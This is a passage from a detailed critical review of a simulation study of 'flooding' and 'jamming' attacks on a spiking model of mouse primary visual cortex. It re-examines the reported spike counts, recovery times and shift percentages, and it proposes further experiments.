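The last column is calculated from the study's results, which give each change in spikes as both a number and a percentage. The average neuron fires about 4.4 times a second during the white flash and about 0.5 times a second during the grey screen that follows. More surprisingly, the network is slightly less active in the middle of the film than during the grey screen before it.

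The stripes are in the same position during both attacks on the gratings, because the attacks come 100 ms and 1,100 ms after the stripes appear and the pattern repeats every 500 ms. The attacks differ only in how long the network has been receiving the stripes. A third attack half a cycle (250 ms) after the second would have shown whether the position of the stripes matters.

Each attack hits a random quarter or half of the network, including both excitatory and inhibitory neurons. Two types of attack, three stimuli, three moments and two sizes make 36 combinations. The researchers ran each combination ten times, for 360 attacked runs.

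The program draws new targets for each of those ten repetitions but keeps the visual input and background activity the same. For every stimulus the researchers used only visual trial 9, together with background trial 99 for the flash, 89 for the film and 29 for the gratings. They picked these mainly because Billeh's team had used them to illustrate the model. The repetitions therefore show how much the result depends on which neurons the attack hits, which is unlikely to be much with tens of thousands of random targets. They cannot show how much the result would change with another showing of the same stimulus or with different background activity.

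### Counting spikes and finding the ones that moved

The researchers divided each run into 30 intervals of 100 ms and calculated two measures for each. The spike count is the total number of spikes from all neurons, attacked or not. The shift percentage is the share of spikes whose timing changed, whether earlier or later.

Take three neurons, A, B and C, in the interval from 600 to 700 ms, with flooding at 625 ms.

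| Neuron | Spikes without the attack | Spikes with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| A | 610 ms, 655 ms | 610 ms, 625 ms, 660 ms |
| B | 640 ms | 625 ms |
| C | none | 625 ms |

The spike count rises from 3 to 5, an increase of 67%. The attack forced three spikes but added only two, because B's forced spike replaced one it would have fired 15 ms later. If every neuron in a network behaved like B, the count would not change.

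Only one of the five spikes in the attacked run, A's first, has the same time as before. The other four do not match, so the shift percentage is 80%. However, López Madejska and colleagues define the measure in words, and it could also be read as covering only spikes that also exist in the unattacked run. In that case, two of three spikes have moved and the result is 67%. The choice of reading matters most when an attack adds or removes many spikes, as flooding and jamming both do.

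The measure does not depend on how far a spike has moved. A's last spike comes 5 ms late, but it would count the same if it were 0.25 ms or 30 ms late. The study sometimes describes a higher shift percentage as a longer delay, but it means only that more spikes have moved.

A high percentage is also hard to interpret without knowing what percentage is normal. The unattacked simulation receives identical input, so any difference between its spikes and those of the attacked simulation must come from the attack. Real neurons have no such reference. When a mouse sees the same film twice, its V1 neurons do not fire at the same times to within a quarter of a millisecond, yet the mouse presumably sees the film well both times.

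To choose a background trial, the researchers ran the flash with ten different ones and found that the median spike count stayed between 10,000 and 20,000. They could have computed the shift percentage between two of these unattacked runs as a baseline for comparison. If harmless differences in background activity also displaced, say, 90% of the spikes, then a 90% shift after an attack would be little evidence of damage to vision.

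The fixed intervals also create a problem for measuring flooding, because an attack cannot change spikes that came before it. Flooding at 1,300 ms comes at the start of an interval, so it can affect every spike in that interval. At 1,875 ms, during the black flash, three-quarters of the interval is already over. The spikes from those 75 ms are the same as in the unattacked run, so they reduce both the rise in the count and the shift percentage. The attacks at 450 and 550 ms fall halfway through their intervals, and the one during the white flash comes a quarter of the way in. Part of any difference between stimuli in the attacked interval therefore comes from where the team placed the attack. Jamming avoids this problem because it always fills its interval. For flooding, counting spikes over the 100 ms after each attack would have solved it.

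### What newer models could add

López Madejska and colleagues write that a more detailed reconstruction of the visual cortex was not available to them. Since Billeh's model appeared, other groups have produced material that researchers could use to test whether the results depend on the model's design.

The most direct improvement would be to use measured wiring. Billeh's team generated connections from rules about which kinds of cells connect and how often. In *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) instead mapped the connections in a small block of one mouse's visual cortex. They also recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched natural films and artificial patterns. A simulation built with this dataset's wiring would contain whatever hubs the real tissue has, so researchers could compare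 an attack on those hubs with an attack on random neurons.

Recordings like these can also be used to fit a model to responses to natural films, whereas Billeh's team relied mainly on gratings. This could settle whether real V1 activity drops in the middle of a film to the level seen with a grey screen, as it does in the attack study. It would help little with the shift percentage, because the recordings track calcium inside the cells, which changes too slowly to time a spike to a quarter of a millisecond. Many models of this kind are also artificial networks that predict a neuron's activity without simulating its membrane potential, so flooding and jamming would have to be redefined for them, much as they were for the maze solver.

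Simulating the whole cortex would address a different weakness. In Billeh's model, spikes that leave V1 have no further effect, and the background input stays the same however badly an attack disrupts the network. If the model included other areas, the disruption could spread to them and return to V1 as altered feedback. The recovery times in the 2025 study might then prove too short, or too long if feedback helps V1 settle. But even a simulation of every cortical neuron would need a realistic LGN and connections tested against recordings to make the timing of spikes more accurate.

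Models of other species would help researchers judge what carries over from mice to people. *A comprehensive data-driven model of cat primary visual cortex* (Antolík, Cagnol and colleagues, 2024) presents a spiking model that was checked against a wide range of anatomical and functional data. In cats, as in humans, neighbouring V1 neurons tend to prefer the same orientation, while in mice neurons with different preferences are mixed together. An electrode affects the cells around it, so in a cat or a human it would disturb one orientation much more than the others. The 2025 study chose its targets at random, which spread the disturbance over all orientations.

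## What did flooding and jamming do to the simulated cortex?

At all nine moments that López Madejska and colleagues tested, flooding raised the number of spikes and jamming removed nearly all of them. Flooding a quarter of the neurons increased spikes by 12.74% to 94.64%, and flooding half increased them by 32.83% to 245.95%. Jamming removed about 93% to 99% of spikes, whether it targeted a quarter or half of the neurons.

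Simple arithmetic raises doubts about both sets of figures. In many of the flooding experiments, the whole network produced fewer spikes than the attack alone should have caused. Jamming a quarter of the neurons should directly remove only about a quarter of the spikes, so most of the loss must come from neurons that the attack supposedly did not jam.

### Spikes gained and lost

The table shows the change from unattacked activity in the 100 ms interval that contains the attack, averaged over ten runs. A quarter of the network is 57,731 neurons and half is 115,462. The last column shows how long the spike count took to return to normal after jamming.

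| Moment | Flooding, 25% | Flooding, 50% | Jamming, 25% | Jamming, 50% | Recovery from jamming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash: white | +21,667 (+21.40%) | +52,742 (+52.08%) | −95,696 (−94.50%) | −99,461 (−98.22%) | 1,100 ms |
| Flash: grey | +11,284 (+89.97%) | +28,815 (+229.7%) | −11,910 (−94.96%) | −12,290 (−97.99%) | 1,100 ms |
| Flash: black | +10,651 (+12.74%) | +27,444 (+32.83%) | −77,413 (−92.60%) | −81,794 (−97.85%) | 700 ms |
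| Film: grey, before it | +12,297 (+78.12%) | +29,422 (+186.92%) | −14,975 (−95.14%) | −15,471 (−98.29%) | 700 ms |
| Film: start | +43,394 (+60.57%) | +96,798 (+135.11%) | −69,636 (−97.20%) | −71,147 (−99.31%) | 600 ms |
| Film: middle | +11,702 (+94.64%) | +30,410 (+245.95%) | −11,714 (−94.74%) | −12,166 (−98.40%) | 600 ms |
| Gratings: grey, before them | +9,673 (+90.43%) | +24,959 (+233.35%) | −10,361 (−96.87%) | −10,613 (−99.22%) | 900 ms |
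| Gratings: start | +20,185 (+34.29%) | +53,337 (+90.61%) | −56,387 (−95.79%) | −58,031 (−98.58%) | 800 ms |
| Gratings: middle | +20,899 (+43.39%) | +52,466 (+108.92%) | −45,119 (−93.67%) | −47,121 (−97.83%) | 900 ms |

In two places the paper presents a change as a new total, as in its statement that the count in the middle of the film "falls to 11,714 spikes". The percentages beside these numbers show that they are changes.

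The percentage increase in spikes from flooding depends heavily on how much the network was already spiking. In the middle of the film, flooding added 11,702 spikes, which nearly doubled the count. During the white flash, it added 21,667 spikes, but this raised the count by only about a fifth.

They also depend on chance. The film and the gratings both begin with the same grey screen, and the attacks before them both came 450 ms into the run. But the visual and background spikes were different random draws, and the unattacked network fired about 15,700 spikes in one case and 10,700 in the other. Flooding half the neurons raised the count by 187% before the film and by 233% before the gratings. That gap of 46 percentage points comes from the random draws, not the picture on the screen, and the ten repetitions could not reveal it because they all reused the same input.

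Flooding half the network added 2.2 to 2.6 times as many spikes as flooding a quarter, at every moment tested. The increase was more than double probably because neurons that fire together also push some of their neighbours over the firing threshold, and a larger group would do this more effectively.

The number of neurons jammed made little difference to the percentage of spikes lost, and López Madejska and her co-authors conclude that an attacker does not need many neurons. But the loss cannot exceed 100%, so differences in the percentage look small near that limit. The effect of adding targets is clearer in the number of spikes that survived. During the white flash, about 5,600 spikes survived when the attack jammed a quarter of the neurons and about 1,800 when it jammed half. Across the nine moments, doubling the targets cut the surviving spikes by a factor of 2.5 to 4. A quarter of the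 network is also a lot of neurons, and the study did not test a smaller fraction.

The paper also calls jamming the more damaging attack. When a quarter of the neurons were targeted, jamming changed the count by more spikes than flooding at all nine moments, although the two were nearly equal in the middle of the film. But when half were targeted, flooding changed it by more at six of the nine. Flooding was a single intervention lasting one time step, while jamming suppressed its targets for 400 steps.

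López Madejska and colleagues attribute flooding's weaker effect to the mixture of cells it hits. A random quarter of the network includes inhibitory neurons, and when flooding makes those fire, they suppress the cells they connect to, which offsets some of the extra spikes. Jamming silences its targets whatever their type. This explanation is plausible, but the same reasoning should apply to jamming, because a silenced inhibitory neuron no longer restrains the cells it connects to. The researchers did not attack excitatory and inhibitory neurons separately, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Flooding only excitatory neurons and comparing the result with a mixed attack of the same size would show how much the inhibitory cells matter.

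### Recovery and the burst after jamming

After flooding, the spike count returned to its unattacked level within 200 to 300 ms at all nine moments. After jamming, it took between 600 and 1,100 ms. The researchers read these times from counts per 100 ms interval and don't say how close the two counts must be, so small differences between these times mean little. Even when the count is back to normal, the timing of the spikes may not be.

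When jamming stopped, the released neurons fired together in a large burst, so the spike count did not recover smoothly. An attack that silences the cortex for a tenth of a second therefore overstimulates it afterwards. The spike losses of 93% to 99% cover only the attack interval, and the burst offsets some of them. A total for the whole run would show how much of the loss was permanent, but the paper reports only the separate intervals. For future work, the paper suggests measuring synchrony across the population, which would capture the burst better than a spike count.

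In two experiments, the burst coincided with a change of stimulus that the network would have reacted to anyway. Jamming before the film and before the gratings ran from 400 to 500 ms, and the picture replaced the grey screen at exactly 500 ms. The recovery times of 700 and 900 ms for these attacks therefore also include the network's response to the new stimulus. In the flash experiment, jamming during the grey interval ended 350 ms before the screen turned black, and the count still needed most of another second to settle, so a strong new stimulus did not immediately return the network to normal.

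The researchers attribute the recovery to the realistic neurons, which gradually resynchronize with the visual input. The currents that follow each spike may explain why this takes so long after jamming. NEST's *glif_psc*, the documentation for one kind of GLIF neuron, lists default settings taken from a single cell in the Allen Institute's database. BrainPy's *glif_psc*, which documents a re-implementation of the same neuron, lists two after-spike currents with these settings, both of which oppose firing. The stronger current fades with a time constant of 10 ms, and the weaker with one of about 333 ms. In cells like this, a synchronized burst would leave tens of thousands of neurons slightly harder to excite for most of a second. The size of this effect would vary between neuron models.

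### Does the small network agree?

The 450-neuron network also gained spikes under flooding and lost them under jamming. It took longer to recover from flooding (about 500 ms) but often recovered faster from jamming (about 600 ms).

The recovery times of the two networks are not strictly comparable. Jamming lasted 500 ms in the small network and 100 ms in the large one, yet the large network took at least as long to recover. Flooding in the small network came 10 ms after the simulation began, when its neurons had hardly started to respond to their input. Some of the apparent slow recovery could therefore be the network settling down after the start.

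The more puzzling difference is in the effect of adding targets. In the small network, jamming removed more spikes each time the researchers added targets, from 50 neurons up to all 450, but in the large one, jamming a quarter of the neurons was almost as effective as jamming half. López Madejska and colleagues suggest that the larger model's size and greater detail may explain this, and say more research is needed.

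### Too few spikes for the number of flooded neurons

The flooding code sets each target neuron to its threshold, which, according to the paper, forces it to fire. If so, flooding a quarter of the network produces 57,731 spikes in a single time step, and the interval around the attack must contain at least that many. In the grey interval of the flash, the unattacked network fired about 12,540 spikes and the attack added 11,284, for a total of about 23,800, less than half the expected minimum. Either at least 33,900 of the targets did not fire, or the study did not count their spikes.

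The same calculation gives these totals for the other moments. Where a total is smaller than the number of targets, "Missing" is the difference.

| Moment | Total spikes, 57,731 targets | Missing | Total spikes, 115,462 targets | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash: white | 122,900 | – | 154,000 | – |
| Flash: grey | 23,800 | 33,900 | 41,400 | 74,100 |
| Flash: black | 94,200 | – | 111,000 | 4,400 |
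| Film: grey, before it | 28,000 | 29,700 | 45,200 | 70,300 |
| Film: start | 115,000 | – | 168,400 | – |
| Film: middle | 24,100 | 33,700 | 42,800 | 72,700 |
| Gratings: grey, before them | 20,400 | 37,400 | 35,700 | 79,800 |
| Gratings: start | 79,100 | – | 112,200 | 3,300 |
| Gratings: middle | 69,100 | – | 100,600 | 14,800 |

The total is too small in 11 of the 18 cases. The true shortfalls must be larger, because this calculation counts every spike in the interval as coming from a target. If the untargeted neurons kept firing at their usual rate during the grey interval of the flash, only about a quarter of the targets can have fired.

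Inhibition cannot explain this gap. Flooded inhibitory neurons can stop other cells from firing later, but they cannot undo the spikes that the attack has already forced, and those alone should exceed the total. Neurons in their refractory period cannot fire when attacked, but with the 3.75 ms period that BrainPy lists, this would affect only about 470 of the 230,924 neurons at any moment in the grey interval. Even if the program sometimes picked the same neuron twice, 57,731 random picks would still hit about 51,000 different neurons.

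A more promising explanation is that setting a neuron to its threshold does not make it fire. According to BrainPy, at each time step NEST first lets this kind of neuron's voltage leak towards rest and adds the effect of any incoming current. It then checks the voltage, and the neuron fires only if the voltage is above the threshold. So a neuron that starts the step exactly at threshold will fall below it before the check, unless enough current is arriving.

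The default cell shows how large the slip is. Its resting potential is −78.85 mV and its threshold is −51.68 mV, a difference of 27.17 mV. Its time constant is 6.2 ms. During one step of 0.25 ms without input, the voltage keeps a fraction e^(−0.25/6.2), or 0.9607, of its distance from rest:

−78.85 + 0.9607 × 27.17 = −52.75 mV

That is about 1.07 mV short of the threshold. To fire in that step, the neuron would need a net incoming current of more than about 256 picoamperes. Without that current, it stays easy to excite for a few milliseconds while its voltage falls back. Flooding would then make a spike much more likely without forcing one. Setting the voltage 2 mV above the threshold would have made this cell fire even with no input.

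To some extent, flooding worked best when the network was receiving strong input, as we would expect if it only nudged neurons toward firing. Flooding a quarter of the neurons added 0.75 spikes per target at the start of the film, but about 0.2 in the film's middle and the three grey periods. The black flash fits this pattern less well, because flooding added only 0.18 spikes per target even though the network was busy. However, the attack came so late that only the last 25 ms of the interval could show its effect.

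The 450-neuron study provides some evidence against this explanation. In that study, setting neurons to their threshold did more damage than raising them by 30 mV, which would take the default cell from rest to well above its threshold. If the threshold setting often failed to produce a spike, the 30 mV increase should have done more damage, unless the cells in that network needed an even larger increase. The paper on the large network also does not specify which NEST neuron model it used, and a different one might make the comparison in another order. The public dataset of *Impact of Neural Cyberattacks on a Realistic Neuronal Topology* includes archived flooding results, so researchers could check whether flooding all 450 neurons produced 450 spikes at once.

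The counts may instead cover only the model's central core, which has a radius of 400 micrometres, takes up 22% of the cylinder and would contain about 51,700 neurons. A random quarter of those is about 12,900 and a half is about 25,900. Every total in the table is larger than the corresponding number, so counting only the core would remove the contradiction. But the paper defines its count as covering all the neurons, and the start of the film would be hard to explain. With only 12,900 targets in the core, each would have had to cause more than three extra spikes on average, including its own, in the 50 ms before the interval ended.

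If the missing spikes mean that most targets stayed silent, the study greatly underestimates flooding. An attack that made 57,731 neurons fire in the grey interval would raise the spike count by at least 360%, not the reported 90%. With half the network targeted, the rise would be at least 820% instead of 230%. The conclusion that jamming does more damage would then need to be rechecked.

### Why did the other neurons fall silent?

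The study reports that jamming during the white flash reduced spikes by 94.50%, leaving 5.50%. If jamming completely silenced a random quarter of the network, all the remaining spikes came from the other neurons, which normally fire about 75% of the total. Those neurons would have fired only 5.5/75, or about 7.3%, of their usual number, losing about 93% of their spikes without being attacked.

The same calculation for the other moments gives losses of 90% to 96% among untargeted neurons when the attack jammed a quarter of the network, and 96% to 99% when it jammed half. The most extreme case was the start of the film, when the 115,462 untargeted neurons together fired fewer than 500 spikes in 100 ms, although they were still receiving signals from the film and the background input.

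Lost excitation could account for some of this. V1 neurons excite one another, so silencing some of them deprives the others of input. Those fire less, which deprives their neighbours in turn. A simple model shows how far this could go. Assume that a neuron's firing rate is proportional to its net input, of which a share s comes from other neurons in the model and the rest from outside. If a fraction f of the network is free from jamming, the activity x of those free neurons, relative to normal, is

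x = (1 − s) + s · f · x, which gives x = (1 − s) / (1 − s · f)

Jamming a quarter of the network sets f to 0.75, so s must be about 0.98 to bring x down to 0.073. With the same s, the model predicts that jamming half the network during the white flash would leave about 1.9% of the spikes, and the study reports 1.78%.

That is a good match, but a share of 98% is very high. Jamming removes inhibition as well as excitation, so s is excitation minus inhibition. If inhibition were stronger, silencing a random quarter of the neurons would make the others fire more. A network with s at 0.98 should also amplify extra spikes as strongly as missing ones. Each spike that flooding forced would then lead to about 50 more, but flooding added less than one spike per target at every moment.

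Real and simulated neurons don't respond in proportion to their input, which helps the explanation somewhat. A neuron needs many signals close together to fire, so removing some can silence it, while adding one usually has no effect. The network could therefore be far more sensitive to jamming than to flooding.

Alternatively, the attack may have hit many more neurons than the researchers intended. The settings file for jamming contains the number of targets, so the altered version of NEST apparently has to choose them itself. The researchers placed their attack code in the part of NEST that manages each time step. If that code chooses a new random quarter of the network at every step, it will reset 99% of the neurons at least once within 4 ms, and each neuron about 100 times by the end of the attack. Hardly any neuron will have time to charge up between resets. Flooding lasts only one step,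 so it will be unaffected.

Redrawing the targets would explain why jamming a quarter of the neurons worked almost as well as jamming half, because both attacks would reach practically the whole network. The results would then not support the idea that an attacker needs only a modest number of neurons.

The number of surviving spikes fits this explanation less well. If each neuron fires normally until its first reset and then stays silent, redrawing a quarter of the network at each step leaves on average 3 steps' worth of activity out of 400, or 0.75%. Redrawing half leaves one step's worth, or 0.25%. In the study, 2.8% to 7.4% of the spikes survived the quarter-size attacks and 0.7% to 2.2% survived the half-size ones. Strong input might let some neurons fire between resets. If the program redrew its targets once per millisecond instead of at every step, the estimates would rise to 3% and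 1%, which is closer to the results. Comparing the two attack sizes doesn't distinguish redrawn targets from lost excitation, because under either explanation about three times as many spikes would survive the smaller attack.

The descriptions of the attacks are evidence against targets being redrawn at every step. In the paper, "each execution performs a random selection of neurons", which suggests one draw per run. In *Eight Reasons Why Cybersecurity on Novel Generations of Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2021), an earlier version of the group's catalogue of attacks, the attacker chooses a list of targets before flooding begins. The small network's results are also evidence against redrawing. The 2025 paper refers readers to the 450-neuron study for the changes to NEST, and redrawing even 50 targets from the 450 neurons at every step would have silenced that network almost completely. Instead,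 its spike count fell gradually as the number of targets rose. Sparser connections among the 450 neurons could explain the gradual fall, since each cell would then have had less excitation from its neighbours to lose.

Both explanations remain hypotheses. Lost excitation must play some part, because jamming silences excitatory cells, but it is uncertain whether it can remove 93% of the spikes from untargeted neurons. The team's code is public in a repository called neural-cyberattacks-complete-topology-V1, and checking where it draws the random targets would show whether they change during an attack. Counting the spikes of targeted and untargeted neurons separately would also test this, because targets that stay the same should not fire during the attack.

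Researchers could also repeat the attack after removing the connections between the V1 neurons, leaving only outside input. Jamming a fixed quarter of the network should then remove about a quarter of the remaining spikes. If nearly all of them still disappeared, lost excitation between V1 neurons could not be the reason.

Even if the simulation works as intended, living cortex might react differently. Researchers could test this in an animal by making a scattered quarter of its V1 neurons sensitive to light, silencing them with light, and recording from the untouched cells among them. If the untouched cells lost around 90% of their spikes, the simulated collapse would be believable. If they lost only a small share, or fired more because inhibition had weakened, the simulated effect of jamming would be too large.

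## Does it matter what the animal is looking at during the attack?

López Madejska and colleagues' results give little support to the claim in their abstract that the attacks had the greatest impact during the film, while "dark and static events exhibit highest resilience". The ranking depends on how impact is measured, and flooding the simulated cortex had almost the same effect during the film as during a blank grey screen that produced equally little activity.

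### How the ranking changes with the measure

The table shows the most and least affected of the nine attack moments when a quarter of the neurons were targets.

| Measure | Most affected | Least affected |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes added by flooding, as a percentage | Middle of the film | Black flash |
| Spikes added by flooding, as a number | Start of the film | Grey before the gratings |
| Spikes lost to jamming, as a percentage | Start of the film | Black flash |
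| Spikes lost to jamming, as a number | White flash | Grey before the gratings |
| Recovery time after jamming | White flash and the grey after it | Start and middle of the film |
| Shift percentage during flooding | Start of the gratings | Black flash |
| Shift percentage during jamming | Start of the film | Grey after the white flash |

The film stands out largely because of the first row. Flooding increased spikes by 95% in the middle of the film and by only 13% during the black flash, though it added nearly as many spikes during the flash. The percentages differ because the unattacked network produced about 12,400 spikes in the middle of the film and 83,600 during the black flash. By number of added spikes, the middle of the film ranks sixth. The start of the film ranks first with 43,394, and the white flash, which is eighth by percentage, ranks second.

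Under jamming, the percentage of spikes lost differs little between stimuli. With half the neurons jammed, the least affected moment is the middle of the gratings rather than the black flash. By number of spikes lost, the black flash is the second most affected, despite its supposed robustness.

The paper's discussion also disagrees with its abstract. In the discussion, the researchers write that both attacks affect the neutral grey screen most, except for flooding during the film. By the abstract's account, the grey screen should have been among the most resilient events because it is completely static. Jamming is another exception to the discussion's claim, because it removed a larger share of spikes at the start of the film than during the grey screen before it. The "dark" event in the abstract can only be the black flash, when the simulated cortex was very active.

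Activity level predicts the percentage increase from flooding well, with quieter moments generally showing larger increases. If we rank the nine moments from quietest to busiest, and again from largest increase to smallest, no moment moves by more than two places. The rank correlation is 0.92, where 1 would mean identical orders.

### The film and a blank screen at equal activity

Two of the flooding attacks can be compared more fairly because both came at the start of a 100 ms interval and the unattacked spike counts differ by less than 2%. One came at 1,300 ms in the flash run, during the grey screen, and the other at 1,600 ms in the film run.

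| | Grey screen after the white flash | Middle of the film |
|---|---|---|
| Flooding, 25% of neurons | +90% | +95% |
| Flooding, 50% | +230% | +246% |
| Jamming, 25% | −95.0% | −94.7% |
| Jamming, 50% | −98.0% | −98.4% |

The largest gap is 16 percentage points, well below the 46 points that random input alone produced between two identical grey screens. These results therefore show no clear effect of the film itself. Recovery from jamming took longer in the flash run (1,100 ms compared with 600 ms), but the black flash interrupted that recovery.

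The effect of flooding at the start of the film is harder to explain by activity alone. Without an attack, the white flash produced more spikes than the start of the film, yet flooding added only half as many spikes to the flash. The film's content may have made the network more excitable. But the attack times also differed, with flooding coming 50 ms after the film appeared, 100 ms after the gratings appeared and 125 ms after each flash began. At 50 ms, many neurons may have been approaching their firing threshold, which would make them easy to trigger. Flooding a flash or grating 50 ms after its onset might add just as many spikes.

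### Which spikes moved?

The next table gives the shift percentage in the interval of each attack. The last column shows how much of the interval had passed before flooding began.

| Moment | Flooding, 25% | Flooding, 50% | Jamming, 25% | Jamming, 50% | Interval before flooding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash: white | 61% | 71% | 33% | 12% | 25 ms |
| Flash: grey | 94% | 98% | 16% | 4% | none |
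| Flash: black | 16% | 29% | 48% | 27% | 75 ms |
| Film: grey, before it | 70% | 82% | 22% | 7% | 50 ms |
| Film: start | 75% | 84% | 66% | 44% | 50 ms |
| Film: middle | 93% | 98% | 29% | 11% | none |
| Gratings: grey, before them | 69% | 84% | 44% | 17% | 50 ms |
| Gratings: start | 95% | 98% | 31% | 11% | none |
| Gratings: middle | 94% | 97% | 31% | 11% | none |

The measure seems to be the share of all spikes in the attacked run that have no match in the unattacked run, including spikes that the attack added. When the animal was viewing the film or the gratings, about half of the interval's usual spikes had probably already occurred by the time of the flooding attack, which could not move them. If the measure ignored added spikes, its value could hardly exceed 50%, but the reported values are 69% to 84%.

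On that reading, the results for the three grey screens agree closely. When half the neurons were flooded during the grey screen before the film, the score could be at most about 83%, even if every spike after the attack lacked a match. The reported score is 82%. For the grey screen before the gratings, the limit is about 85% and the reported score is 84%. So these two scores are lower than the 98% for the grey screen in the flash run because the attack came after a delay, whereas the flash run had none.

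The same problem probably explains much of the black flash's robustness. When flooding hit a quarter of the neurons, about 79,200 spikes kept their times (84% of about 94,300). When it hit half, about 78,800 did (71% of about 111,000). Doubling the number of targets should have displaced many more spikes if those spikes had not yet occurred, so most of them had probably occurred before the attack struck at 1,875 ms. The sudden change to black may also have driven the neurons so strongly that they fired on time despite the attack. The exact spike times without an attack would show which explanation is right.

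During jamming, the shift percentage falls as the attack gets stronger, so a low percentage indicates a thoroughly silenced network. In the grey part of the flash run, jamming half the neurons left about 250 spikes, of which only about 10 (4%) had shifted. Most of the 250 probably occurred in the first few milliseconds, before the untargeted neurons lost their usual input.

After the attacks, the spike counts returned to normal, but many spikes remained shifted in time. In the flash run, the shift percentage stayed around 40–60% after flooding and settled at 50–70% after jamming. In the film run, it ended at 40–50% after flooding and 50–60% after jamming. With the gratings, it mostly stayed above 80% after either attack. The researchers therefore rank the gratings, not the film, as the most affected stimulus by this measure. They interpret the lasting shifts as a substantial delay that is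 not visible in the spike counts.

### How far can one extra spike spread?

In a recurrent network, where neurons connect back to one another, changing the timing of one spike can change the timing of many others. If a neuron fires early, a neuron that receives its signal may reach its threshold sooner, or reach it when it otherwise would not have, and then pass the change on.

In the early maze simulations, first-layer neurons had no connections to one another. López Bernal and colleagues found that the shift percentage in that layer rose linearly with the number of flooded neurons, since only the flooded neurons' spikes moved. V1 neurons, by contrast, are heavily interconnected, so the number of displaced spikes is not necessarily proportional to the size of the attack.

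Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019) tested this sensitivity in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, using a model of rat touch cortex with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. They saved the simulation's complete state at one moment and restarted it twice, changing only the random numbers behind its biological noise, such as the frequent failure of synapses to pass on a spike. Within 20 ms, the difference between the neurons' voltages in the two runs had reached more than half of its eventual size.

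They then fixed the random numbers, so that two restarts would otherwise be identical, and added a single spike to one neuron. The two runs still drifted apart, though more slowly, until they differed to a similar degree. Even a tiny pulse of current that moved most spikes by less than 0.05 ms eventually had this effect. To test whether the connections between neurons caused the drift, they replayed recorded spikes to each neuron separately, so that no neuron could pass a change on. An extra spike then caused only a small, brief disturbance.

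If the mouse V1 model behaves similarly, a single extra spike could produce a large shift percentage a second later, just as flooding 57,731 neurons did. The shift percentage would then be a poor measure of the attack's strength. The attack study provides slight evidence of this, since the shift percentages outside the jamming interval were similar whether the attack had hit a quarter or half of the neurons.

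The V1 model seems less prone to drift, since around half of the spikes at the end of the film runs still matched the unattacked run. This is likely because the model received the same visual and background input in both runs. Nolte and colleagues found that weak input from the thalamus could temporarily overcome the chaos in their model and make neurons fire with millisecond precision.

Small disturbances also spread in living cortex. In *Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex*, researchers used light to trigger spikes in single neurons of awake, resting mice and monitored the surrounding network. Extra spikes in one layer 2/3 neuron quickly changed activity over a wide area, mostly by exciting other neurons. The researchers could decode where the extra spikes had come from despite large fluctuations in ongoing activity. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks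 is achieved through anti-correlations* cites work by Houweling and Brecht in which rodents detected a rapid train of spikes in a single neuron of touch cortex.

So cortex can respond to a very small intervention, and an animal may even notice it. But if one neuron can disturb a wide area, widespread displacement of spikes is weak evidence of serious damage.

### What would two ordinary viewings score?

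A rough calculation suggests that the missing baseline, the shift percentage between two unattacked runs with different random inputs, would be high. Suppose that a stimulus sets the time of each spike, but that the spike varies around this time with a standard deviation of 1 ms on each viewing. The chance that it falls within the same 0.25 ms step on two viewings is then about

0.25 / (1 · √2 · √(2π)) ≈ 0.07

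Two showings of the same film would therefore score about 93% without any attack. If the stimulus did not control spike times, the score would be even higher, because a neuron that fires at random five times a second has only about a 0.1% chance of firing in any particular step. A score of 40–80% would then mean that the attacked run resembled the unattacked one more closely than a second showing would.

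Some of what looks like noise in many recordings may come from input or behaviour that the experimenter has not tracked. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, tracked the whisker movements of mice while recording from neurons in touch cortex. More than 70% of the spikes came in periods lasting milliseconds after a touch, and responses often varied as little as theoretically possible. However, spike timing that is precise to milliseconds can still score very high on a measure that uses quarter-millisecond steps.

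Whether displaced spikes matter also depends on how the brain uses them. In *Causal Inference and Explaining Away in a Spiking Network*, researchers added very weak noise to a model network that represents an angle. This shifted the spike times noticeably but hardly changed the error in the angle read from the network. With 30 times as much noise, the spike patterns looked completely different, but the error rose only modestly. *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory* describes a model whose spike times also differ from trial to trial, even though its output neurons are deterministic.

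These models show that a network can preserve information even when the timing of its spikes changes. They do not establish that V1 works this way, and the precise responses that Hires and colleagues recorded are a reason to think timing matters. In either case, the measure would be more useful if it tolerated small shifts. For example, if it counted a spike as moved only when the same neuron had no matching spike within 5 ms, the 1 ms variation in the example would almost disappear from the score, while larger displacements would remain.

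### Realistic input and natural scenes

López Madejska and colleagues call all three stimuli realistic and write that they aim to recreate real-world visual conditions. The stimuli are realistic in that they change over time and reach V1 through a model of the LGN. Only the film is also natural, meaning that it shows the kind of scene found outside the laboratory. Flashes and drifting gratings are standard laboratory tools, so any conclusion about natural vision rests on two and a half seconds of one film.

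The researchers infer that attacks do more damage when a stimulus moves. But they used only one film, one grating and one flash sequence, so they cannot separate the effect of motion from the effects of brightness, pattern or duration. They propose testing static gratings and colour images, since all three stimuli were black and white.

Each stimulus also had only one set of LGN spikes. Billeh's team had picked that set to illustrate their model, so it may be an especially clear example of the model's behaviour.

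The simulated animal never moves its eyes or body. In a living animal, turning the head changes the picture across the whole retina, and Hires and colleagues list uncontrolled behaviour as one source of variation in spiking. Movement might also make an attack more effective. Flooding added by far the most spikes just after the film replaced the grey screen, and a quick turn of the head also replaces one view with another. If the sudden change made the network vulnerable, such changes could be common in everyday vision, and measurements from the quiet middle of the film would underestimate the effect.

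### Runs that would separate content from activity

Researchers could answer much of this question with the existing model because, according to the Allen Institute for Brain Science, its LGN module responds to arbitrary visual stimuli. They could take ten natural film clips and make a scrambled copy of each, with the same brightness, contrast and pace but no recognisable objects. They could then show both versions at four contrast levels to vary the network's activity.

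For each version, they would plot the number of spikes an attack adds or removes against the unattacked count. If the natural and scrambled clips fall on the same curve, activity level explains the result. A consistent gap at equal activity would point to an effect of natural content. Ten clips, each in two versions and at four contrasts, make 80 stimuli. Running each stimulus once unattacked, once flooded and once jammed would take 240 runs, fewer than the 360 attacked runs in the original study.

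Experiments should deliver every attack at the same delay after the stimulus appears and count spikes over the following 100 ms. Additional runs at several delays would show whether the large effect at the start of the film comes from the film's content or from the network's response to a sudden change. Showing a single still frame from each clip would test the claim about motion.

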